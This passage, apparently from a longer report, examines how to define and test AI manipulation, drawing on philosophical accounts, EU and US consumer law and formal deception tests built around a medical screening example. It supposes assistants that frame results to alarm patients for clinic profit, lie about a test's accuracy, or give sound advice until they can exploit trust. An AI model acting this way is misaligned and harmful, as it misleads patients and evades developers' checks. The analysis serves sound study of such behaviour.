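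Philosophers disagree about whose ideals determine whether influence is manipulative. Noggle's 1996 account uses the speaker's. Others, including Jason Hanna, use objective ideals, and Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent. Suppose an assistant sincerely holds that patients should ignore base rates and judge by the test result alone. Leading a patient to an estimate of 50% is then not manipulation by the assistant's own ideals, which imply that the patient should if anything be more worried. The assistant is still leading the patient astray by objective ideals.

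As Klenk points out, using the speaker's ideals has the advantage of keeping the parallel with deception, where what matters is what the deceiver believes. An assistant that has honestly misread the patient's file then isn't a manipulator. But a developer can treat facts and reasoning differently. A test could use the facts as the speaker sees them, as the deception test does with q, and still apply an objective standard to what follows from them. That would excuse the assistant that misread the file, but not one that has convinced itself to ignore base rates.

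Gorin objects to Noggle's account because people also manipulate others for their own good. The doctor with the 90-year-old patient thinks she should decline the treatment, so her decision doesn't fall short of his ideals. One could reply that her reasons still fall short, but that brings Noggle's account close to Renzo's.

### Heuristics that respond to reasons

In The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Neil Levy disputes the assumption so far that heuristics are defects for speakers to exploit. He describes reasoning as, roughly, the capacity to respond appropriately to information, and argues that fast, automatic processes often have this capacity. Experienced handball players, for example, choose worse moves when they have time to think. People tend to accept a default option partly because they take it as a recommendation, and Levy explains framing effects much as Sher and McKenzie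 do. If a nudge supplies information that such a process can use, it gives the person a reason and doesn't bypass their rational agency.

Levy adds that explicit arguments can mislead people just as well. Many people accept the argument that all elephants have big ears and Dumbo has big ears, so Dumbo is an elephant, even though the conclusion, while true, doesn't follow from the premises. He concludes that what makes an influence disrespectful is the attempt to mislead someone by giving a mental process, fast or slow, the kind of input it handles badly.

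Levy's standard is stricter than it may sound. One of his examples of a misleading input is statistics given as percentages instead of counts. By this standard, an assistant that gave a patient percentages in order to confuse them would be manipulating them, even if heuristics are generally rational.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, sympathises with this view but thinks it needs a clearer account of the processes involved. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy can say that the process is misfiring, but describing a process as fast, effortless and unconscious doesn't explain what it means for it to misfire.

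Parmer therefore describes nudges in terms of particular rules of thumb, such as doing nothing if you lack the information for an informed choice. A nudge is a feature of a situation that lets someone use a rule they are disposed to use. The person is nudged when something triggers that disposition, and acts on the nudge only if the rule then determines what they do. People can reason well while being nudged, because many of these rules are good and people can drop a rule when they see a better way to decide.

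The patient may be following the rule "believe a positive result about as strongly as the test is accurate." This rule works well when the prior is 50%, as it might be for someone with clear symptoms, because a likelihood ratio of 10 then gives a probability of 91%. In screening, where the prior is 1%, it overshoots by a factor of ten. The rule may have served the patient well before, so using it isn't foolish. A patient who drops it when given n also shows the flexibility that Parmer wants.

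But an assistant that knows when the rule fails can send m in exactly those cases. Parmer warns about this kind of manipulation, in which designers use people's ability to guide themselves to lead them to the designers' own ends. So the assistant can be at fault even when the heuristic is reasonable. This is the strongest reason to ask how the speaker chose a message rather than which mental process it engages.

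### Would the belief survive disclosure?

Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, give two conditions on the speaker that together make an influence non-manipulative. Suitable Reasons requires that speakers offer only reasons they regard as supporting the conclusion. Testimonial Honesty requires that they intend to give relevant and truthful information and don't hide information pertinent to their intentions. An assistant that sends m to convince a patient that the chance of disease is 50% violates Suitable Reasons, because the assistant itself put the chance at only 9.2% on the same evidence.

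Some influences offer no evident reasons, such as placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Dowding and Oprea count these as manipulative to some degree unless the influencer explains them, and measure the degree with a hypothetical disclosure test. The more it would embarrass the influencer to announce what they did and why, the more manipulative the influence. A cafeteria could announce with little embarrassment that it put fruit at eye level because people tend to take what they see there and it wants them to eat healthily. A supermarket would be more embarrassed to announce that it sold its eye-level shelves to the highest bidder because people tend to take what they see there. One can also ask whether the people influenced would feel manipulated if they heard the announcement.

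Embarrassment is not much use with software, but the listener's reaction can be turned into a formal test of belief, which goes beyond what Dowding and Oprea propose. Let D be a true account of how the speaker chose message m. The message passes if

|f(m, D) − f(m)| ≤ ε

where f(m, D) is what the listener believes after receiving both the message and the account, and ε is a small tolerance. In words, the belief has to survive the listener's learning how the speaker chose the message.

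This test handles framing well. A doctor who quotes survival rates mostly when an operation is safer than usual can explain the habit, and the patient's belief stays at 67%. The assistant trained to sound encouraging would have to admit that it always quotes the survival rate, so the patient would learn nothing from the choice and return to 50%. Only the assistant fails the test, although both speakers used the same words and produced the same belief. The assistant also fails when it lies about the worthless medical test, because a patient who learns of the lie and the medical test's real accuracy moves from 9.1% to 50%.

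In that last result, however, disclosure leaves the patient much further from the truth. The test measures whether a belief depends on ignorance of the speaker's methods, and a belief can be wrong without depending on that ignorance. If the assistant sends m only because it is the clinic's standard sentence, and tells the patient so, a patient who neglects base rates will probably stay at 50%. The message then passes the test despite a 41-point gap. Knowing a speaker's methods also doesn't always protect people, since the simulated users who understood sycophancy still spiralled.

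Sound messages can fail as well. Klenk describes a politician who wins an election with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it. Voters might not have voted for her if they had known she didn't care. A patient who learns that the clinic profits from treatment may stop believing an accurate figure. Disclosing only facts that bear on the claim would not always prevent this, because a speaker's motives often bear on it.

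The result also depends on which listener the test uses. An ideal listener who already knows the speaker's policy learns nothing from D, so every message passes. The test is therefore informative only for listeners who may be wrong about the speaker. Someone also has to write D. For a trained system, the true account might be only that this sentence earned more reward in training than others did, and a patient may not know what to make of that. A developer who explained it more helpfully would be choosing how to frame it, which raises the question of whether the explanation itself bypasses the patient's rational agency.

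### Four cases compared

To compare the accounts, the motives in each case need to be fixed:

- **The warning.** A health agency prints a photograph of a diseased lung on cigarette packets. Smokers already know the statistics, and the fear it causes is in proportion to the danger.
- **The surgeon.** A surgeon thinks that a patient will give the risks of a worthwhile operation too much weight. She says "90% survive" instead of "10% die" because patients who hear this agree more often, and the patient doesn't notice.
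- **The interview.** A candidate who is usually untidy wears a suit, as candidates do, hoping to seem more reliable.
- **Message m.** An assistant knows that m will leave the patient at 50% and sends it instead of n because the clinic earns money from treatment.

The entries show whether each account, applied to these cases, would count the influence as manipulative. The philosophers did not give these verdicts themselves.

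| Account | Warning | Surgeon | Interview | Message m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change that Bayes' rule doesn't license | Yes | Yes, if the frame carries no information | Yes, if the suit carries no information | Yes |
| Literal bypassing | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covertness (Carroll and colleagues) | Low | High | Low | High |
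| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | No | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| Agency turned against itself (Renzo) | No | Yes, if she consents because of the wording | Arguable | Yes |
| Speaker's ideals (Noggle) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Objective ideals (Hanna) | No | No, if the surgeon is right | Yes, if the impression is false | Yes |
| Heuristics as reasoning (Levy) | No | No, if the frame works as a recommendation | Arguable | Yes |
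| Formal disclosure test | No | Depends on the patient's trust in her | No | Yes |

The photographic smoking warning is the clearest case against defining a bypass of rational agency as any change in belief that Bayes' rule doesn't license. The photograph contains no new information, so an ideal listener wouldn't change their beliefs after seeing it. But if a smoker knew the figures and still underestimated the danger, the photograph may bring their estimate closer to what the figures support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such warnings, and dressing up for an interview, as problems for any account that condemns all non-rational influence.

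Wearing a suit to a job interview is harmless mainly because interviewers expect it and can allow for it. An AI system's polished, confident prose creates a similar impression, but people have had less time to learn how little it may reveal about the care behind an answer, so it could influence them without their realizing it.

The accounts differ most on the surgeon's case, because she means well and may be right. Her behavior tends to be excusable under accounts based on the result, but not under those based on the method. A developer who wants an assistant to encourage patients for their own good has to decide which of these standards to use.

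Every account except literal bypassing agrees about message m, but that agreement depends on the assistant's motive. Suppose the assistant sends m with no idea of its effect. It then isn't deliberately failing to track reasons, planning to exploit anyone's agency or trying to make a belief fall short, so it doesn't commit the wrong that Gorin's, Renzo's and Noggle's accounts describe. The patient is still at 50%. Most of these accounts therefore cover a narrower wrong than the deception test, which doesn't require intent, and can't replace it.

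Whether an AI system can commit that wrong is in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out many designs and keeps those that make people buy or vote as its owner wants. The algorithm might settle on designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone. One could also say that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care to prevent such designs.

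Klenk's idea of negligence seems the most useful of these for a developer because it is about the process that selected the message. The developer can look at what training rewarded, and can change the base rate to see whether the assistant's message changes with it. If neither the reward nor the message depends on what patients have reason to believe, then the developer is responsible for the avoidable part of the gap, regardless of the assistant's intent. But a system that gives sound advice for months because trust will be useful later would pass this check on every message until it took advantage of that trust.

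## Legal and formal standards between the two listeners

The same advertisement can mislead some people and not others, so courts applying consumer law have for decades had to decide whose misunderstanding counts. The European Union and the United States both use the standard of a reasonable person, who is neither an ideal listener nor a statistical average of real ones.

### The EU's average consumer

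Under Article 6 of the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice can be misleading even if its information is factually correct. The practice has to be likely to deceive the "average consumer" and to lead that consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. A clinic that sold treatment with message m ("right about nine times in ten") therefore couldn't defend itself just by proving the message true.

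The directive's preamble describes the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, allowing for social, cultural and linguistic factors. Judges decide how such a person would typically react by using their own judgement rather than a statistical test. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace the idea to a 1979 case in which the EU's highest court preferred informing consumers to banning commercial practices. That approach works only if consumers can use the information they get, and critics have long complained that it ignores cognitive biases.

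An Italian court put this complaint to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which answered it in *Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024). From January 2015 to July 2018, the lender Compass Banca offered customers personal loans together with insurance against risks not necessarily connected with the loans. The insurance was optional, but customers signed both contracts at the same time. Italy's competition authority thought this presentation led people to see the loan and the insurance as a single offer.

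The authority wanted seven days between the two signatures. Compass Banca refused, but offered to contact customers a week after they signed, ask whether they still wanted the insurance, and pay the premium for that week. The authority rejected the offer. In November 2019 it ruled that the practice was aggressive, prohibited it and fined the company €4.7 million.

On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the CJEU whether the average consumer was *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational decision-maker of economic theory, or whether the concept should also reflect research on bounded rationality (the limits on people's attention, memory and reasoning). This is close to asking whether f should be an ideal listener or a human one.

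#### The answer in Compass Banca

An advocate general may give the CJEU an independent opinion before it rules on a case. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024* argues that the average consumer need not be perfectly rational. Emiliou reasoned that "reasonably" observant doesn't mean perfectly observant, and that the EU would hardly have passed a law against distorting consumers' behaviour if it thought they always acted rationally. He concluded that the average consumer may be rational in some situations and boundedly rational in others, such as when buying something under emotional stress.

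The CJEU kept the existing definition of the average consumer but accepted that cognitive biases can impair that consumer's decisions. A risk of bias isn't enough. Someone must "duly establish" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice would materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably informed, observant and circumspect person.

EU law therefore counts part of the gap g(m) between a person's belief and the ideal listener's. It ignores errors that only a very credulous person would make, and counts errors that a reasonable person would make if they are large enough to change a decision and the evidence for them is good enough.

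The CJEU also considered whether offering the loan and insurance together was unfair in itself. The offer wasn't on the directive's list of practices that are always unfair. It also wasn't aggressive in itself, because an aggressive practice involves harassment, coercion or undue influence, and framing doesn't necessarily put pressure on anyone. But it could be misleading if it made customers think they needed the insurance to get the loan. Compass Banca maintained that it had told customers otherwise, and the CJEU left that question to the Italian court.

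The blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) interprets the judgment as requiring strong evidence of bias. Hinrichs and De Hert agree, and expect courts in different countries to disagree about what evidence is strong enough. The blog post also argues that better behavioural data couldn't settle the standard, because judges are partly deciding how much protection consumers ought to have. This seems right, because a fitted listener equation can predict that a patient will reach 50%, but it can't determine whether the clinic or the patient should bear the consequences of that mistake.

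#### Applying it to the screening test

An authority acting against a clinic that used m to sell treatment could try to show that reasonable patients neglect base rates. The evidence looks fairly good, since most of the gynaecologists in Gigerenzer's training session badly overestimated the risk from similar figures, and it would be odd to expect more of patients than of doctors. The authority would also have to show an effect on what patients buy. If patients accept treatment only when they think their risk is above 60%, m doesn't change their decision, and the practice isn't misleading under Article 6, however wrong their estimate is.

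The authority might have an easier route under Article 7 of the directive, which treats leaving out material information that the average consumer needs as misleading. The CJEU explained that a "reasonably well informed" consumer has general knowledge, not information specific to the transaction. If ordinary patients can't be expected to know that only 1% of people like them have the disease, a clinic that omits the figure may be misleading them, whether or not they neglect base rates. This route covers patients who start from a wrong prior, but the authority would need the evidence about bias for patients who know the prior and don't use it.

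### The reasonable consumer in the United States

American law once protected a much less careful listener. In the 1930s a company sold about a million dollars' worth of "Rejuvenescence Cream", which it advertised would bring the texture of youth to the skin. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the company to stop using the name. The company replied that no straight-thinking person could believe a cream would make them younger.

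In *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944), Judge Clark rejected this argument. He wrote that the law was for the public, "that vast multitude which includes the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". The FTC didn't need to produce a customer whom the advertisements had fooled, because their capacity to deceive was enough. Clark was following the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Standard Education Society* (1937), which held that a statement can deceive inexperienced people even if experts see through it, and that nobody has a duty to suspect the honesty of those they do business with.

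The listener in these cases resembles Sobel's credulous receiver, who takes the accepted meaning of every message as true. The rule works well against false claims, since a company can always stop making them, but less well against misunderstandings of true claims, because there may be no wording that everybody understands.

The FTC (1983) made the reasonable consumer its general standard for deception in a policy statement from which two of its commissioners dissented. Under this standard, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. The statement quotes a 1963 FTC case that discusses the few people who think all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. A baker who sells pastry made elsewhere under that name isn't legally deceiving them.

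This reasonable consumer has some human limitations. The FTC accepts that reasonable people may read a headline and skip the text below it, so accurate small print doesn't necessarily correct a false headline. An interpretation can be reasonable even if most people don't share it. A practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", though the statement gives no figure for this minority.

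That last rule suits an audience like the one in Stengard and colleagues' experiments, where some people almost entirely ignored base rates and others used them. Under the FTC's rule, a clinic couldn't defend m by pointing to the patients who understood it if enough others misunderstood it and reasoned as one could fairly expect.

#### When the audience is one person

In both systems, the standard changes if a seller targets a particular group. The FTC would judge an advertisement selling a cure to terminally ill people by its effect on an ordinary terminally ill person, who may be more susceptible to exaggerated claims. It would judge an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. The EU directive similarly refers to the average member of a targeted group.

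AI assistants make the targeted group harder to define. If an assistant chooses its words for each patient after a long conversation, the group could shrink to that one person. Its average member would then be the patient, including their errors, so the legal standard would come close to the human listener. A court could resist this by asking how a reasonable person in the patient's position would have reacted, but it would still have to decide which of the patient's traits belong to that position and which are mistakes. Hinrichs and De Hert report a related criticism, that the average consumer is a less realistic benchmark when companies use data to find and exploit individual biases.

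### The AI Act's manipulation clause

The EU's AI Act applies to more than sales. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if four further conditions hold:

- The technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
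- It causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The wording refers to the decisions of the people affected and doesn't mention an average consumer. Taken literally, it implies a standard based on the actual human listener. But under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), authorities will ask whether a system is likely to impair the choices of an "average" individual within the group it targets, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. That standard would be close to the one in consumer law.

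Despite the word "purposefully", the guidelines don't require a human to have intended the manipulation. As Stevens & Bolton explain, the AI system itself can deploy the techniques. That would cover an assistant that learned in training to send m because it led to more bookings. The harm condition, which the deception test lacks, could still exclude this case, since a patient who has a cheap and harmless follow-up test they didn't need may not have suffered significant harm.

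The prohibition in Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's guidelines as its first interpretation of that article. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that the guidelines aren't binding and that each case needs its own assessment. A court could therefore read the clause differently and look at the person actually affected.

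EU consumer law may also change. In October 2024 a Commission review concluded that the existing directives didn't protect people adequately online, and the Commission planned a Digital Fairness Act in response. In February 2026 the Council of the European Union's *Conclusions on the 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2026) supported action on manipulative interface design and addictive features. AKD's *The Digital Fairness Act* (June 2026) still described the act as a forthcoming proposal. The act could better protect people against the exploitation of their weaknesses online. But given the EU's recent turn towards deregulation, Hinrichs and De Hert leave open whether the Commission will strengthen this protection or keep the average-consumer standard as it is.

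### Combining the listeners in a formal test

Judges can decide case by case which errors are reasonable, but a developer training an AI system needs a rule that a computer can apply to millions of messages. The three rules that follow were constructed for comparison. Each draws on published ideas, but none is itself a published definition.

All three use a version of the deception test with a tolerance. For a listener f, the avoidable error of a message is

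E_f(m) = |f(m) − q| − (the smallest |f(m′) − q| that any available message m′ would give)

This is how much closer to the speaker's credence q another message would have left the listener. A message fails for f if its avoidable error is more than five percentage points. The rules differ in which listeners and which messages they consider:

- **Either listener.** A message fails if it fails for the ideal listener or for the human one.
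- **Plausible set.** A message fails if it fails for any listener in a set F of plausible models.
- **Truth first.** A message fails if the speaker takes it to be literally false. The rule then compares the remaining messages by their effect on the human listener alone.

The table shows the first and last of these applied to the patient with c = 1 and d = 0.5. The assumptions are that the assistant can send only these four messages, both listeners believe what they hear, and neither infers anything from silence. The last two columns show what happens if clinic rules forbid n ("about 9 have the disease").

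| Message | Ideal listener | Patient | Either listener | Truth first | Either listener, without n | Truth first, without n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 9.2% | 50% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| n | 9% | 9% | Passes | Passes | – | – |
| "The test is worthless" | 1% | 9.1% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Silence | 1% | 1% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

As long as n is available, both rules give the answers one would want. Most of their problems appear when it isn't.

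### Failing a message that misleads either listener

Requiring a message to pass for both listeners rules out deceptive messages that would pass for only one of them. Message m and the positive result that reaches a patient through three channels fail for the human listener, while the lie about the worthless test fails for the ideal listener. The requirement also rules out an assistant telling patients nothing but encoding their results in punctuation, because the human listener's belief stays at 1%.

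Applying the rule takes as much psychology as applying the human-listener test, because someone still has to estimate c and d. If the estimates are wrong, the ideal listener offers only partial protection. Suppose a developer uses Benjamin's unpaid one-shot estimates, under which a patient's errors cancel after m. Then m passes for both listeners, and the rule misses any real patient whom m alarms.

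The assistant can also mislead patients about things other than the claim in question. Exaggerating how painful the disease is, for example, might frighten a patient into treatment while leaving both listeners at 9%.

The rule wrongly forbids some messages because of patterns that only an ideal listener would notice, such as the assistant's exclamation marks.

Its more serious fault is that it can rule out every available message. If clinic rules forbid n, all three remaining messages fail. The true report leaves the patient too alarmed, while the lie and silence leave the ideal listener too calm. Changing the number in the lie doesn't help, because the assistant must claim a likelihood ratio of at least 4.3 to satisfy the ideal listener and at most about 1.6 to satisfy the patient.

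A developer could turn the rule into a score and have the assistant choose the message that minimizes the larger of the two listeners' errors. The assistant would then prefer to lie, as it did before the ideal listener was added, but the new lie would mislead both listeners. Its best choice is to claim that the test has a likelihood ratio of about 1.95 when the true value is 10. The ideal listener then ends at 1.9% and the patient at 16.4%, each about 7 points from q. The larger error is 41 points for the true report and 8 for silence.

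### Failing a message that misleads any plausible listener

With a set of listeners, the developer doesn't have to choose a single estimate. Benjamin's review gives five pairs of values for c and d, and under three of them m leaves the patient more than five points from q. So m fails if the set includes all five pairs. If patients adopt the figure they hear, n passes under all five.

This needs less precise psychology but more judgement, because the developer has to decide which listeners to include in the set. With c fixed at 1, m passes if every listener has d between 0.9 and 1, but fails if the set also includes someone with d = 0.85, who would end at 17%. The test still misses errors that nobody thought to include, such as a reaction to tone when the listeners in the set differ only in c and d.

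Adding a listener who never changes their mind to the set does no harm, because they stay at 1% after any message, so no message has an avoidable error for them. But suppose the set includes a patient who doubles every figure they hear because they think medical chatbots play down bad news. After n, this patient believes their risk is 18%. The false statement "about 4 or 5 have the disease" would have left them at about 9%, so the rule rejects n, the most helpful true message, because of a single distrustful listener.

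Economists have studied similar sets of listeners, though mainly to help speakers persuade them. In *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion*, Massicot and Langbort assume only that the listener behaves almost like a Bayesian, without specifying the listener's errors. Such a set seems useful for a deception test because it would require very little knowledge of psychology. Suppose F contains every listener whose odds are within a factor of two of the ideal listener's. After m, their beliefs range from about 5% to 17%, so m fails.

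The range after n is almost the same, because the ideal listener ends at about 9% after both messages. The set includes people who misunderstand m and follow n, but also people who follow m and misunderstand n, so n fails too. Narrowing the factor to 1.5 lets both messages pass. No such set can separate the two, because m is worse due to people finding it harder to use, and a uniform bound on error contains no information about which messages are hard.

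*Rationality-Robust Information Design*, by Feng, Ho and Tang, uses a different kind of set, made up of listeners who form correct beliefs but sometimes choose the wrong action. They make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The speaker doesn't know how error-prone the listener is and looks for a strategy that does reasonably well across the possibilities. All these listeners would believe 9.2% after m, so m passes however badly they then choose. This kind of robustness protects a speaker's plan against noisy behaviour but doesn't address the patient's mistaken belief.

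To separate m from n, the set must therefore include some evidence about wording, such as the experiments in which physicians did better with counts than with probabilities.

#### Counting how many listeners are misled

The FTC's "significant minority" suggests a less drastic version. The developer gives each model in F a weight for the share of reasonable people it describes, and fails a message only if it misleads more than some share t of them:

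fail m if (the share of listeners with E_f(m) > 5 points) > t

If 5% of patients double every figure and t is 10%, n passes. If half of patients have d = 0.5 and n is available, m fails. Setting t just above zero gives a rule close to Clark's, in which almost any credulous listener is enough to make a message fail. Raising t moves the rule towards the Danish pastry example.

The developer now needs to know how common each kind of listener is, as well as which kinds exist. A threshold also leaves small groups unprotected. At t = 10%, training would not penalize an assistant for misleading 9% of patients, however badly. A separate limit for vulnerable groups would reduce this danger, much as the EU directive separately protects particularly vulnerable consumers.

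### Requiring truth before comparing effects

A human-listener test can favour a lie because it treats false messages as acceptable alternatives. Applying a truth requirement first rules out false messages, so the assistant can't send the lie about the worthless test, and an accurate report won't look deceptive compared with that lie.

The two steps of the truth-first rule have separate precedents. Sobel defines lying by the accepted meaning of a message and deception by its effect on the receiver. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are a wider category than lies and easier to assess because they don't depend on intent. Under the truth-first rule, the assistant considers only messages that meet a requirement of this kind, then chooses the one that would leave the patient closest to q.

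When n is available, m fails because n is also true and leaves the patient about 41 points closer. The distrustful patient who doubles every figure also causes less trouble, because the false figure that would have suited them is no longer available and so can't make n fail.

The truth requirement needs a rule for what counts as literally true, though it needs no model of how people update their beliefs. Message m is roughly right if it refers to everyone screened, but badly wrong if it refers to the chance that a positive result is correct. Message n is true only because it says "about". A strict requirement would also reject harmless simplifications, such as telling a child that a vaccine teaches the body to fight germs. The second step needs the same estimates of c and d as any human-listener test.

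Truth first still allows the assistant to exploit a patient's biases, provided it uses true statements and moves the patient towards q. Suppose the patient is at 50% after m, and the assistant adds a moving story about a real person whose positive result was a false alarm. An ideal listener already knows that false alarms happen and learns nothing from the story. If the story brings the patient down to 9%, the message passes, even though the assistant offset one error with another. Whether this is objectionable depends on which account of manipulation one accepts. The message might fail the disclosure test if learning why the assistant chose the story would send the patient back towards 50%.

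#### When there is no good true message

If clinic rules forbid n, the assistant can only report the result or stay silent. The report leaves the patient's belief at 50%, and silence leaves it at 1%, which is 33 points closer to q. The accurate report therefore fails the truth-first rule, and silence passes. The rule stops the assistant from lying, but it favours hiding a positive test result from a patient who may be ill.

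If the weighted Bayes rule correctly describes how patients react to empty messages, the assistant would get an even better, almost perfect score by saying "Your result has arrived." This message is true and contains no information about the disease, but it would move this patient to 9.1% by making them neglect the base rate.

A developer could add a duty to report results. This would rule out silence and the empty message, leaving m as the only permitted message. It would have no avoidable error and would pass, with the patient still at 50%. Passing it would be correct, since the assistant couldn't have done better, but a developer who checked only whether messages passed wouldn't learn that patients were leaving badly misinformed. The developer would also have to record the remaining error and look for the clinic rule or missing explanation that caused it.

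The duty to report also requires a list of what patients are entitled to know. EU law leaves much of that list to judges, who ask what information a consumer needs in the context, but for a computer somebody has to write the list in advance. This is easy enough for a screening result. For an assistant that answers questions about anything, the developer would have to decide which omissions matter in conversations that nobody has foreseen.
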